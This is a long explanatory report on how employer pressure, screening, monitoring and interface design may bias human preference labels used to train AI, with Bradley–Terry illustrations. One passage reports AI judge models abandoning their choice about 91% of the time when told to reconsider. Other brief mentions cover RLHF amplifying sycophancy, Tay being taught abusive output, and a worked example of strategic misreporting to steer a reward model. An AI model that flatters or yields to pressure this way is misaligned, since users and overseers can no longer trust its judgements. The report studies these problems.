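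Causation may also run the other way in some of these correlations. An employer may start monitoring because staff are already wasting time, which would make monitoring appear to cause the bad behaviour. The results for stress have a similar limitation. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. Raters who receive agreement scores and corrections are getting feedback.

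Employees also seem to care who can see the data. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) summarises a study in which 886 people responded to descriptions of monitoring systems. When managers had access to the data, people reported more anxiety about being evaluated, felt their privacy was more invaded and were less accepting of the system. They were reacting to imagined workplaces, so the results don't show that people would work differently. But the results fit the idea that people worry more about a record when someone with power over them can see it.

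### Factual labels and value-laden labels

Students, voters and online workers gave more accurate answers under some kinds of accountability, while people in Tetlock's experiment and in the advertising agencies shifted toward their audience's views. The difference may depend on whether the audience wants a correct answer or a particular opinion. Applying this explanation to AI labels is an inference, because none of these experiments compared factual and value-laden judgements of AI replies.

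Accountability should usually improve factual labels. If two replies give different doses of a medicine, the client presumably wants the rater to choose the correct one, so a rater who wants to please the client has the same reason to look up the dose as one who wants to be right. The main danger is that the client is mistaken. If the client's answer key contains an error, a rater who expects a penalty for disagreeing may repeat the error even after spotting it.

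Accountability is more likely to distort labels that depend on value judgments. Looking things up can't settle whether a chatbot should give an opinion on a wealth tax, and a rater who knows that the client prefers neutrality can save effort by choosing the neutral reply. If the rater doesn't know the client's view, having to explain the choice might make the rater compare the replies more thoughtfully. But this requires that the rater can't guess the client's view either, and a company that says nothing about its views on political answers may still have a public reputation for caution.

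Many comparisons involve both facts and values. One reply about a medicine might give the right dose bluntly, while the other gives a slightly wrong dose with more sympathy and more warnings. A named rater may be more likely to catch the wrong dose, but also more likely to reward the warnings because the company would want them. A single preference label combines these effects. Since they favor different replies, named raters could choose each reply as often as anonymous raters do, but for different reasons. A researcher who compared only the totals would then find no effect of identifiability.

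## What pressure are the people who label AI data under?

Raters who can guess what answer a client wants have little reason to give it unless the client, or a vendor working for it, can reward or punish them. AI companies and their vendors can do this because they write the guidelines, choose who gets work, withhold pay for work they reject, and run software that records raters' screens and hours. Workers' testimony and vendors' own rules are good evidence that raters face these pressures, but poor evidence of how many labels the pressures change.

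### Hiring, pay and layoffs

AI companies rarely employ their raters directly. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), identified at least 30 companies that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Some are outsourcing companies that hire staff or contractors to serve a client. Others run online platforms where independent contractors pick up tasks one at a time and are paid only if the client approves the work.

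Raters come from many backgrounds. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals who have lost their jobs, underemployed writers, full-time workers looking for extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton who wanted to earn money before starting a PhD. In December 2024 he saw an online ad for Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI.

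Pay varies widely too. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. A quarter relied on public assistance. AWU-CWA is a union that organises such workers, so people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Reportedly Set to Hire Thousands of ‘AI Tutors’* reports pay of up to $65 an hour in early 2025 at xAI, which calls its raters tutors.

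As with Chile's farm workers, how easily raters can be influenced depends on how much worse off they would be without the job. Low pay does not necessarily make them easier to influence, since a tutor on $65 an hour may have more to lose than someone on $15. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes labellers in Kenya as underpaid, but even a badly paid job there may be hard to replace.

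Raters can also lose work for reasons unrelated to their labels. In September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 people from its labelling team, according to Business Recorder's *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). The company had told staff it was shrinking its team of generalist tutors. When asked for comment, it pointed to a post about its hiring for roles across domains.

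Vendors can lose work just as suddenly. In 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen, a vendor whose workers had helped train the model now called Gemini. A year earlier, after complaints and union organising, US workers on the project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. Google had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, and Silva found that a single client can provide as much as 48% of a vendor's revenue. A vendor that depends so heavily on one client has its own reason to deliver labels the client will like, and may pass that pressure on to raters. But instability could also weaken the pressure, because raters who expect a project to end soon whatever they do have less to gain by pleasing the client.

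Some raters say employers punish people who complain. Fortune (2025) reports a complaint alleging that GlobalLogic, a vendor that supplies raters to Google, illegally silenced workers who discussed their pay. One of them, a team leader named Levario, said the company introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. Silva also cites reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic fired workers improving Gemini who had raised concerns about pay and conditions. When data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied employing them and pointed to the vendors.

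These disputes are about pay and working conditions, not ratings. They may still affect labels, because a rater who has seen colleagues lose their jobs for complaining may hesitate to challenge a guideline.

### Written guidelines

Guidelines can push labels in a known direction because they tell raters which answers the client prefers. xAI is an unusually clear example. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a reprint of a Business Insider investigation, describes internal documents for the people training xAI's chatbot, Grok. One document told these tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It said that understanding societal issues was important, but called wokeness "a breeding ground for bias". The sample prompts included "Is it possible to be racist against white people?"

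A tutor who reads this knows roughly which answers xAI would dislike. Business Insider also spoke to seven current and former employees, so there is good evidence of what the company asked for. There is no comparable evidence of how many tutors chose a reply they would otherwise have rejected. Some may have agreed with the guideline, and others applied it only to extreme cases.

The guideline also stated the task openly. A tutor who follows it by marking down a "woke" reply might do the same if nobody could trace the label. The documents are therefore better evidence that an employer can influence labels than that identifiability changes them. Identifiability matters most for tutors who disagree with the guideline, because they could ignore it more safely if their labels were anonymous.

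Vague guidelines create a different problem by exposing workers to arbitrary judgements. In *Taking a HIT* (2016), McInnis, Cosley and colleagues studied comments by workers on Mechanical Turk, many of whom were frustrated that clients, called requesters, rejected their work without explaining why. One worker asked for very clear standards so that people could complete a task "the way the Requester wants them to". Guidelines that make it easier to conform also protect workers from arbitrary judgements, so removing such guidelines would not necessarily make raters feel freer to disagree.

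Raters are also likely to rely more on guidelines when they don't know enough to judge a reply themselves. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A rater who can't tell whether an answer about chemistry is correct may judge it by its tone, its length, or whatever the guidelines reward.

After Google changed the rules for people who rate Gemini's answers, critics worried that it was lowering standards for technical subjects, and some raters apparently agreed. Google replied, in a statement quoted by Android Authority, that raters also give feedback on things like style and format. It added that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help to measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work. But combining ratings doesn't remove a bias that raters share, so if a guideline shifts everyone's ratings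 in the same direction, the company could mistake greater compliance for a better product.

### Screening by agreement

Screening can change the labels even if no rater hides an opinion. In work published in 2022, OpenAI used a 75% agreement cut-off to screen raters for InstructGPT, which could exclude careful applicants with different tastes as well as careless ones.

Suppose 100 people apply for a labelling job. Half prefer cautious answers to political questions, as the client does, and half prefer blunt ones. If 80% of the first half and 50% of the second half pass the screening, the client hires 40 people who prefer caution and 25 who prefer bluntness. About 62% of the labels on those questions will favour caution, even though the applicants were evenly divided and every rater answered candidly. Making the labels anonymous after hiring would not correct this imbalance.

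Ongoing agreement checks also give raters a reason to adjust their answers. Suppose a vendor compares 20 of a rater's labels with the client's answers and drops anyone who matches fewer than 15. A rater who agrees with the client 80% of the time would still fail about one check in five by chance. Raising that agreement to 90% would reduce the risk to about 1%, so the rater has an incentive to aim well above the 75% cut-off.

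Some of the extra agreement would come from raters reading more carefully, which is what the client wants. But on contested questions, like the one about a wealth tax, it may come from raters predicting the client's opinion.

A vendor could also require raters who disagree to discuss an item until they agree. This improves the label if one of them has misread a reply and admits it. If neither has made a mistake, the label may depend on who is more senior or more stubborn, and the dataset will show them agreeing when they didn't. A rater paid a fixed amount per task has another reason to give in, because time spent arguing is unpaid. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. NVIDIA's raters, by contrast, judged each item independently, and its team dealt with disagreement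 afterwards.

Outsiders know little about which of these procedures companies use now. NVIDIA named the vendors for its open dataset, but Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which labelling services they used. Some information comes from leaks, such as the internal documents Cox (2026) used in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* to show that people read ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI's cut-off for InstructGPT is therefore useful as history, but it is not a reliable guide to how companies select raters in 2026.

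### Losing pay for rejected work

Mechanical Turk's terms let a client reject a worker's answer for any reason, refuse to pay for it and still keep it. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, and many clients accept only workers with a high rate. One rejection in 20 tasks leaves a newcomer with 95% approval, while one in 2,000 leaves an experienced worker with 99.95%. New workers therefore have the most reason to avoid answers that a client might reject.

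To learn how workers deal with this risk, McInnis and colleagues invited people to comment on the marketplace's November 2012 terms. The 391 participants, all in the United States, left 1,092 comments, 437 of them about rejection. They accepted that clients should be able to reject careless or dishonest work, but complained about unfair rejections, such as when a client's own software failed or a client gave a vague reason like "invalid".

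Workers mostly responded by avoiding unfamiliar clients and those with bad reputations, and by preferring short, simple tasks with obvious standards. Some also changed how they worked. One had used a character counter to write 50 characters more than the minimum, to be sure it was enough. Another said that many workers spent hours researching how to avoid unfair rejections, and so had less time for good work.

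These comments show that the fear of rejection affects which tasks people take and how much they write, but not that anyone chose an answer they thought was worse. The lack of such reports is only weak evidence that nobody did, because participants were commenting on a legal agreement and had little reason to mention individual answers. The sample is also one-sided, as McInnis and colleagues acknowledge, because clients face risks too, including careless work and collusion between workers.

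This selectiveness could bias preference labels even if no rater changes a verdict, as with peer reviewers who decline to sign. Long political comparisons with no obviously correct answer would go to people who worry less about rejection or feel confident that they know what the client wants.

Workers also have some power over clients. During the study, McInnis and colleagues introduced a software bug, and 36 workers emailed them within minutes. The researchers' ratings on Turkopticon, a website where workers review clients, fell sharply. They stopped the task and replied to everyone, and by the end of the day their ratings were higher than before. A client that answers complaints may reduce workers' fear of rejection while keeping its right to refuse bad work.

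Newer platforms can impose larger penalties. According to Terac's *Account Standing, Holds, and Appeals*, the platform checks every timesheet, and workers who commit any time or work fraud lose all pay for the project, even for hours they really worked. Someone who had worked 40 hours at $25 an hour would lose $1,000. The rule doesn't cover disagreement with the client, and a staff member reviews an account before banning it. The rule should therefore have little effect on honest workers' labels, unless they fear that a reviewer will mistake an unusual pattern of answers for cheating.

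A threat to withhold pay pushes labels in a particular direction only if raters know what the client prefers, for example from a guideline that favours neutral answers. The same is true of other reasons to please a client.

### Software that records screens and time

*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a screen-monitoring notice from the platform Outlier in August 2026. On some projects, Outlier captures an image of the worker's screen about once a minute, and in some circumstances it records video. The images may include other browser tabs and private notifications. Automated checks can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. Workers who refuse monitoring can't do paid work on projects that require it, but they can still take other projects.

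Scale AI says its identity checks and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and ensure accurate payment. It also says workers turn on the screen recorder themselves. Fraud is a real problem, and AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. When someone labels data through a bought account, the platform hasn't checked that person's identity or skills. A client that wants French doctors to compare medical answers needs a way to check that it gets them.

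Privacy advocates and Scale AI disagree about whether the checks go too far. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that Outlier let advertising and analytics tools track people while they worked, made workers scan their faces repeatedly and ignored their requests for their own data (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). According to Popular AI, researchers found up to 19 trackers and said the records could be used to replay a work session. No regulator has ruled on the complaints. Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and says that it discloses its practices and that workers consent to them.

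The dispute is about privacy, and these allegations are not evidence that monitoring changes anyone's labels. The vendor can already link labels to accounts, so the recording mainly adds information about how the rater worked, such as whether they looked up a fact, pasted the question into a chatbot or left the task open while doing something else. Still, a rater who worries about losing an account over a single image may also choose labels more cautiously.

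*digital boss* (Salomons, 2026), a worker's account of an AI training platform, suggests how monitoring can make workers less careful. The platform, which Salomons joined in late 2025, required software that tracked time and scored productivity. Salomons thought the time tracking was a reasonable way to stop people from lying about their hours. But the productivity score counted mouse movement as work, so anyone who sat still to read or think appeared idle. Workers whose score fell below 65% risked restricted access to tasks.

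Salomons began moving the mouse while reading, then stopped taking tasks that involved reading or watching videos, because they would lower the score however well they were done. This is one person's experience, mostly of matching images and writing prompts, and Salomons doesn't describe changing a judgement to suit the client. But if a platform scored comparisons of long chatbot replies the same way, it would penalise the raters who read most carefully.

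## What have experiments on labels for AI found?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people who rate AI answers to be named or anonymous while changing nothing else. AI companies or their vendors may have run such tests privately. In the closest published experiments, researchers changed what people thought their choices were for, how a labelling screen looked, or which answer a rater appeared to have chosen. Huang and Fu let image labellers see each other's work but measured effort, not preferences between AI answers.

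### Giving up money to train a fairer AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game to test whether people choose differently when they know that an AI will learn from them. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

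Their first experiment had 213 participants from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each played 24 rounds as the person receiving offers, half from other people and half from an AI. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. They told 110 randomly chosen players that their choices would train an AI they would play against in a later session. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

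The players who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers than the other group did, but accepted fair offers about as often. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no clear difference. But the players who thought they were training an AI had a selfish reason to be strict. If the AI learned to make better offers, they would benefit in the later session, when the bonus would be three times as large.

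In a second experiment, with 335 people, one group expected to meet the AI they trained, while another was told that only other participants would meet it. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than a third group that heard nothing about training, with no clear difference between the two. TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, reports similar results from a further version in which nobody in the study would meet the trained AI.

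The test statistics in the 2023 paper imply that training widened the gap in acceptance of unfair offers by about 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, the gap was about 0.62 for people training the AI for themselves and 0.69 for people training it for others. These effects are substantial compared with the average gap of 0.6 that De Quidt and colleagues found in other tasks when they openly asked people for a favour, which was between groups they had pushed in opposite directions.

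Fairness cost participants little money in these experiments, however. The researchers paid a bonus for only one randomly chosen round, at 5% of the amount won, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. Treiman and colleagues accept that people might not give up larger sums. This limitation matters less for raters, who usually lose nothing directly by choosing one reply over another.

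The players also had to guess what the AI would learn. It might have learned which offers people accept, or how to keep as much money as possible for itself. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would behave differently if they knew the AI's goal. Raters generally have a clearer idea of how their choices will affect the model, because they know the developer wants more answers like the ones they prefer.

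### Purpose and identity

The researchers had to pay each player a bonus, so they could connect choices to Prolific accounts in every group. Players who weren't told about training were therefore as identifiable as players who were. The groups differed in what they believed their choices would be used for, so the experiments are evidence that this belief affects choices, but not that identifiability does.

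The same distinction applies to the question about a wealth tax. A rater might enjoy reading the blunt reply but think that a chatbot with millions of users shouldn't take sides. If so, the rater would sincerely choose the cautious reply as training data, with or without a name on the label. A researcher who compared this label with what the rater reads in private might mistake the difference for an effect of social pressure. A developer might not want to remove that difference, because the label records how the rater thinks the chatbot should behave.

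Players in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI", and a webcam icon stayed on the screen when the offer appeared. The other players saw neither. Treiman and colleagues meant these as reminders that an AI was learning, but a picture of a camera could also make people feel watched. Some players may have rejected unfair offers to look principled to whoever they imagined was watching.

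The reminders may also have hinted at what the researchers hoped to find. A player who reads "train AI" in every round might conclude that the study is about making AI fair, and try to help. This would be a demand effect, and it too could occur even if both groups were equally identifiable.

### Habit, calculation and reading the notice

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU press release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again changed their choices to train the AI to be fair, whether or not they could benefit directly.

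The researchers then invited the players to repeat the task and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept behaving differently. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. Some players may also have missed the new instruction or not believed it, like the American voters who doubt that their ballots are secret. If pressure from a client has similarly lasting effects, raters who have spent months learning the client's preferences may not start labelling differently as soon as the vendor removes their names.

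The players' motives are less clear. The researchers didn't ask them about their strategies, and Kool told WashU that the players might not have been thinking about future consequences at all. "They could just be taking the easy way out", he said, by following a natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the AI learned to respond to offers instead of making them. This reversed the selfish incentive. A player who will later propose splits of $10 to the AI can keep $9 if it has learned to accept $1. Accepting unfair offers during training would therefore earn that player money immediately, and more later from a compliant AI. Across three experiments, people training an AI rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people relied more on intuition than on calculation.

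This is good evidence that the players weren't simply maximising their earnings, but weaker evidence that they weren't thinking ahead. Someone could think ahead carefully and still value a fair AI more than a few cents. Similarly, a rater might pass up a chance to please the client because they care how the chatbot will treat its users.

Unlike consent forms, experiments usually make sure that people notice the important instruction. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some players decide whether their choices would train an AI and whether to read about how this worked. Most agreed to the training, but most chose not to read about it. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read about it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a brief notice and detailed information led to similar reading times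 and changes in behaviour.

The players chose whether to read, so the comparison isn't fully random. Those who did may have been more conscientious people who would have rejected more unfair offers anyway. But the result fits the idea that a notice affects only people who read and absorb it. A clause in a vendor's terms saying that clients can see raters' names might have no effect on raters who skip it. They would be much less likely to miss a correction addressed to them personally.

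### When a rater can gain by misreporting

People who want to influence an AI may have a reason to give labels they don't believe. In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell study preference models trained on data that leaves out something that affects the labels, such as the rater's identity. They prove that standard training methods then combine raters' preferences according to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

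In a hypothetical example, Ana, Ben and Cleo compare four replies to the question about a wealth tax. One is blunt, one cautious, one vague and one off-topic. Ana and Cleo rank them in that order. Ben swaps the blunt and cautious replies but otherwise agrees. Each rater compares all six pairs, making 18 comparisons in total. When every pair appears equally often, a reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula ranks the replies by how many comparisons they win.

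| Reply | Wins if everyone is honest | Wins if Ben misreports | Wins if all three misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Cautious | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Vague | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Off-topic | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If everyone is honest, the blunt reply wins. Ben can make the cautious reply come first by falsely labeling the vague and off-topic replies as better than the blunt one, which takes two wins away from the blunt reply. The cautious reply then wins even though two of the three raters prefer the blunt one. But Ana and Cleo can do the same thing to the cautious reply. If all three misreport, the vague reply ties for first, although nobody really ranks it higher than third.

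An ordinary paid rater would find this hard to do, because it requires knowing roughly how the others will vote and seeing the right comparisons. One rater among thousands also has little influence on the final model and usually gains nothing from changing it. The trick also requires more than two replies, because if the blunt and cautious replies were the only ones, Ben could do no better than choose the one he prefers.

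Coordinated groups have more influence. Treiman and colleagues recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The case shows that some people will make an effort to change what an AI learns, although Tay's users were not giving preference labels. A group could try something similar by voting on a public site that compares models.

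Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters have an incentive to misreport, but not how many act on it. The bargaining experiments suggest that people change their choices when they know an AI will learn from them. However, they mostly chose more fairly, and the players in the 2025 study passed up a chance to train the AI for their own profit.

Secrecy could make this kind of misreporting easier. An auditor who saw all of Ben's labels together might notice that he had ranked an off-topic reply above a good one. If the same labels were anonymous and not linked to each other, they would look like two careless mistakes. But as with the skating judges, someone could also use a record that exposes manipulation to punish honest disagreement.

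Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial solution in which the reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. The developer could then see that raters were divided over the blunt reply, but not whether they sincerely disagreed, were careless or had misreported. In the researchers' experiments, this approach identified hidden influences on the labels and made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

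### How the screen changes the label

Labels can also change when raters' incentives and audience stay the same. Beck's (2025) LMU Munich dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports an experiment in which a large group of people labelled hate speech. Some saw the classification tasks together on one screen, while others saw them split across two. The layout significantly affected the labels. The raters' first language, which Beck could not assign at random, was also related to how they labelled.

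A second study found that people became slightly less likely to label a statement as hateful or offensive as they worked through more examples. This may reflect fatigue, boredom or getting used to unpleasant language. If people rated anonymously first and under their names afterwards, researchers could easily mistake this drift for an effect of identifiability.

Beck also tested how people check labels that appear to come from an AI. People who said they were more sceptical of AI checked the labels more accurately. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label if reporting the error meant supplying the right value. Extra work can therefore discourage disagreement. If a vendor showed raters the client's preferred reply and asked only those who disagreed to write an explanation, agreement might rise even if every label were anonymous. The vendor might then conclude that its raters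 shared the client's taste, when some had agreed only to avoid writing an explanation.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues as evidence that simple changes in the wording of instructions or the display also shift raters' preferences when they compare AI behaviour. The effects of such changes can be hard to separate from the effect of being identifiable. For example, a screen that adds the rater's name and a notice about auditing also has more text, looks more official and may remind people to read carefully.

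### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

Wu's own experiment tested whether raters notice when the reply they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After ten of the comparisons, they saw one reply and had to explain why they had chosen it. In four of these ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

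Raters didn't report the switch in 91% of the 200 switched cases, and 39 of the 50 raters reported no switches at all. One rater compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the rater praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

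This result suggests that a fluent written explanation doesn't prove to an auditor that the rater originally preferred the reply, though asking for reasons may still encourage raters to think. But these replies may have been especially easy to confuse. They were at most 500 characters long, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would produce about 50%. People might notice a switch more often if they had chosen between two very different political answers.

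Nine people who never reported the switching during the task described it in a questionnaire at the end. They may have noticed at the time and decided not to contradict the researcher. Workers needed an approval rate of at least 95% to take part, so they had some reason to avoid trouble. But they may also have assumed that the website had made a mistake, or realised what had happened only when they thought back for the questionnaire. Wu didn't vary whether participants were identifiable, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

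Wu also tested social pressure directly, using AI models as judges. After a model chose one reply, Wu told it that the other was much better and that it should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with valid results, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time. A company therefore can't assume that replacing human raters with AI judges will remove the effect of pressure, though this result isn't evidence about how people respond.

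### When inconsistent raters change the majority

In their work on unstable preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of requests that meant the same thing but used different words. About 17% of the time, the same person's scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

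Ghafouri and colleagues then found that raters who were more consistent than the median scored requests about 13 points higher for harm, on average, than less consistent raters. Removing the highly inconsistent raters therefore made the overall judgements stricter and reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

Inconsistency may not account for all of this large change, because removing people at random would also reverse some verdicts, especially where a small group was almost evenly split. The link between consistency and strictness may also come partly from how the researchers measured consistency. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, because their scores have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

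Carelessness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and answered consistently on clearer items. The raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted little of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

Researchers looked more closely at 44 cases in the PRISM data where someone had given different scores to identical exchanges. They judged that 25 involved no real preference. Another 14 seemed to reflect preferences formed on the spot, and these people may have had sensible reasons for both scores. A neutral answer about a controversial celebrity can seem balanced if the rater is thinking about fairness and evasive if they are thinking about usefulness. A guideline or a remark from a client could affect which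 of these the rater thinks about.

The Bradley–Terry formula can illustrate why pressure changes a rater's choices more when the rater's own preference is weak. Suppose a wish to please the client adds 0.4 to the cautious reply's score. If the rater otherwise likes both replies equally, the chance of choosing the cautious one rises from 50% to about 60%. If the cautious reply already leads by 3 points, the chance rises only from about 95% to 97%.

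But people can be inconsistent without giving in to pressure. A rater who isn't reading closely may not be thinking about the client either. Tiredness, or the distress that concerns Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, could also make scores vary from day to day. And a wish to please the client is unlikely to make raters give the same routine greeting very different scores.

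## How large must the effect be to matter, and how can it be measured?

The Bradley–Terry model predicts raters' choices from the difference between two answers' scores. Pressure toward one kind of answer fits in as an extra term:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B) + *b* × (*c*(A) − *c*(B)))).

Here *r* is the score that reflects raters' private views, *c* is 1 for a cautious answer and 0 for a blunt one, and *b* is the strength of the pressure toward caution. Suppose raters privately score the cautious reply about a wealth tax 0.4 lower than the blunt one. With no pressure, 40% of them choose the cautious reply. If *b* is 0.8, the difference becomes +0.4 and 60% choose it, even though raters privately score it lower.

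The pressure has no effect if both answers are equally cautious, because *c*(A) − *c*(B) is then zero. A company comparing two versions of a chatbot that both refuse to take sides would get the same result with or without the pressure. Equal pressures in opposite directions also nearly cancel. If half of the raters feel a push of 0.8 toward caution and the other half feel an equal push toward bluntness, the first half choose the cautious reply 60% of the time and the second half 23%. The overall share is 41.5%, close to the 40% expected without pressure.

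### What a few points can do to a ranking

Public rankings usually convert these scores to an Elo-style scale, like the one used in chess. A difference of 1 in the Bradley–Terry score equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 rating points, so a pressure of 0.8 would raise a cautious model by about 139 points relative to a blunt one. On 22 November 2026, only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in Arena's ranking of chat models, *Text Arena* (2026). Losing 139 points would have put the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, below DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena lists at a hundredth of Gemini's price.

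A pressure of 0.8 is only an illustration, and much smaller ones could matter. Moving a model's share of the votes from 50% to 55% adds 35 rating points, about the gap between first and fifteenth place. Moving it from 50% to 51% adds seven, which was the leader's margin over second place. These figures assume that the pressure affects every comparison. If only one comparison in ten is between a cautious reply and a blunt one, a shift of five percentage points in those labels changes the overall share by half a percentage point, or about 3.5 rating points. Arena's visitors have no employer to please, so this problem is more likely in a company's private tests with paid raters.

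Formatting is a useful comparison because researchers have measured its association with votes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare chatbots. They added terms for features such as bold text and headings to the Bradley–Terry model. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into 54% against 46%. Adjusting for formatting moved one Mistral model from 9th place to 33rd. When the researchers also adjusted for length and language, 36 models moved by at least ten places.

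A pressure that shifted labels by four or five points could therefore noticeably change a ranking. Removing such a shift may not improve the ranking, however. Zilinskas and colleagues could not tell whether bold text sways voters or whether better models organise their answers more clearly, and the adjusted rankings did not clearly agree better with tests of the models' abilities. Arena has also adjusted for length and formatting by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* reports that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models when Arena introduced the adjustment.

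Pressure from an employer would be harder to adjust for. Researchers can count bold phrases, but they can't tell from a label why the rater chose it. If one model always gives cautious replies and the others never do, its estimated score will be *r* + *b*, and researchers can't determine how much of that total comes from pressure, however many votes they collect.

### Why more raters don't remove a shared bias

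Developers often treat disagreement between raters as random error. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the underlying assumption that each answer has a fixed value, to which each rater adds a random bias drawn from a standard logistic distribution. That distribution centres on zero, so the biases favour answer A as often as answer B and tend to cancel in a large sample. Pressure from a shared employer shifts the centre of the distribution, so the average bias shifts too.

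In the wealth-tax example, 100 independent labels would give a 95% interval of about 50% to 70% for the cautious reply. With 10,000 labels, the interval would narrow to between 59% and 61%. The honest share is 40%, so the extra labels would make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distressed raters may favour answers that immediately validate the user's feelings. Averaging across raters would not remove this shift, even if they worked independently. Raters who share a vendor, schedule and material may also give similar labels, which reduces how much information each extra rater adds. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

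Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to look for signs that raters' distress affects their labels, which is still a hypothesis. The audit would give chatbots 200 prompts, some from users in distress, and check for the kind of answers that strained raters might reward. Even a clear pattern would not show that strain caused it, because a company may have wanted a warm chatbot. They accept that only records of individual raters or a controlled labelling experiment could settle the cause. They also identify a weakness in the usual check on reward models, which compares them with labels kept out of training. If those labels come from the same raters, a reward model that has learned the raters' bias will look more accurate because of it.

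The evidence is better for another shared bias, a preference for conventional text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters still tended to find an answer more helpful if a language model gave its wording a higher probability. This may partly be good judgement, since conventional wording can be easier to follow. The preference probably has little to do with being observed, but it suggests that a shared bias can run through a large dataset. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that such effects persist as the amount of preference data grows.

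### How training can amplify the bias

A chatbot trained on biased labels can end up more biased than the labels. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the last step of RLHF, when the developer trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores. For two possible replies, the ideal result is

odds after training = odds before training × e^(*k* × score difference),

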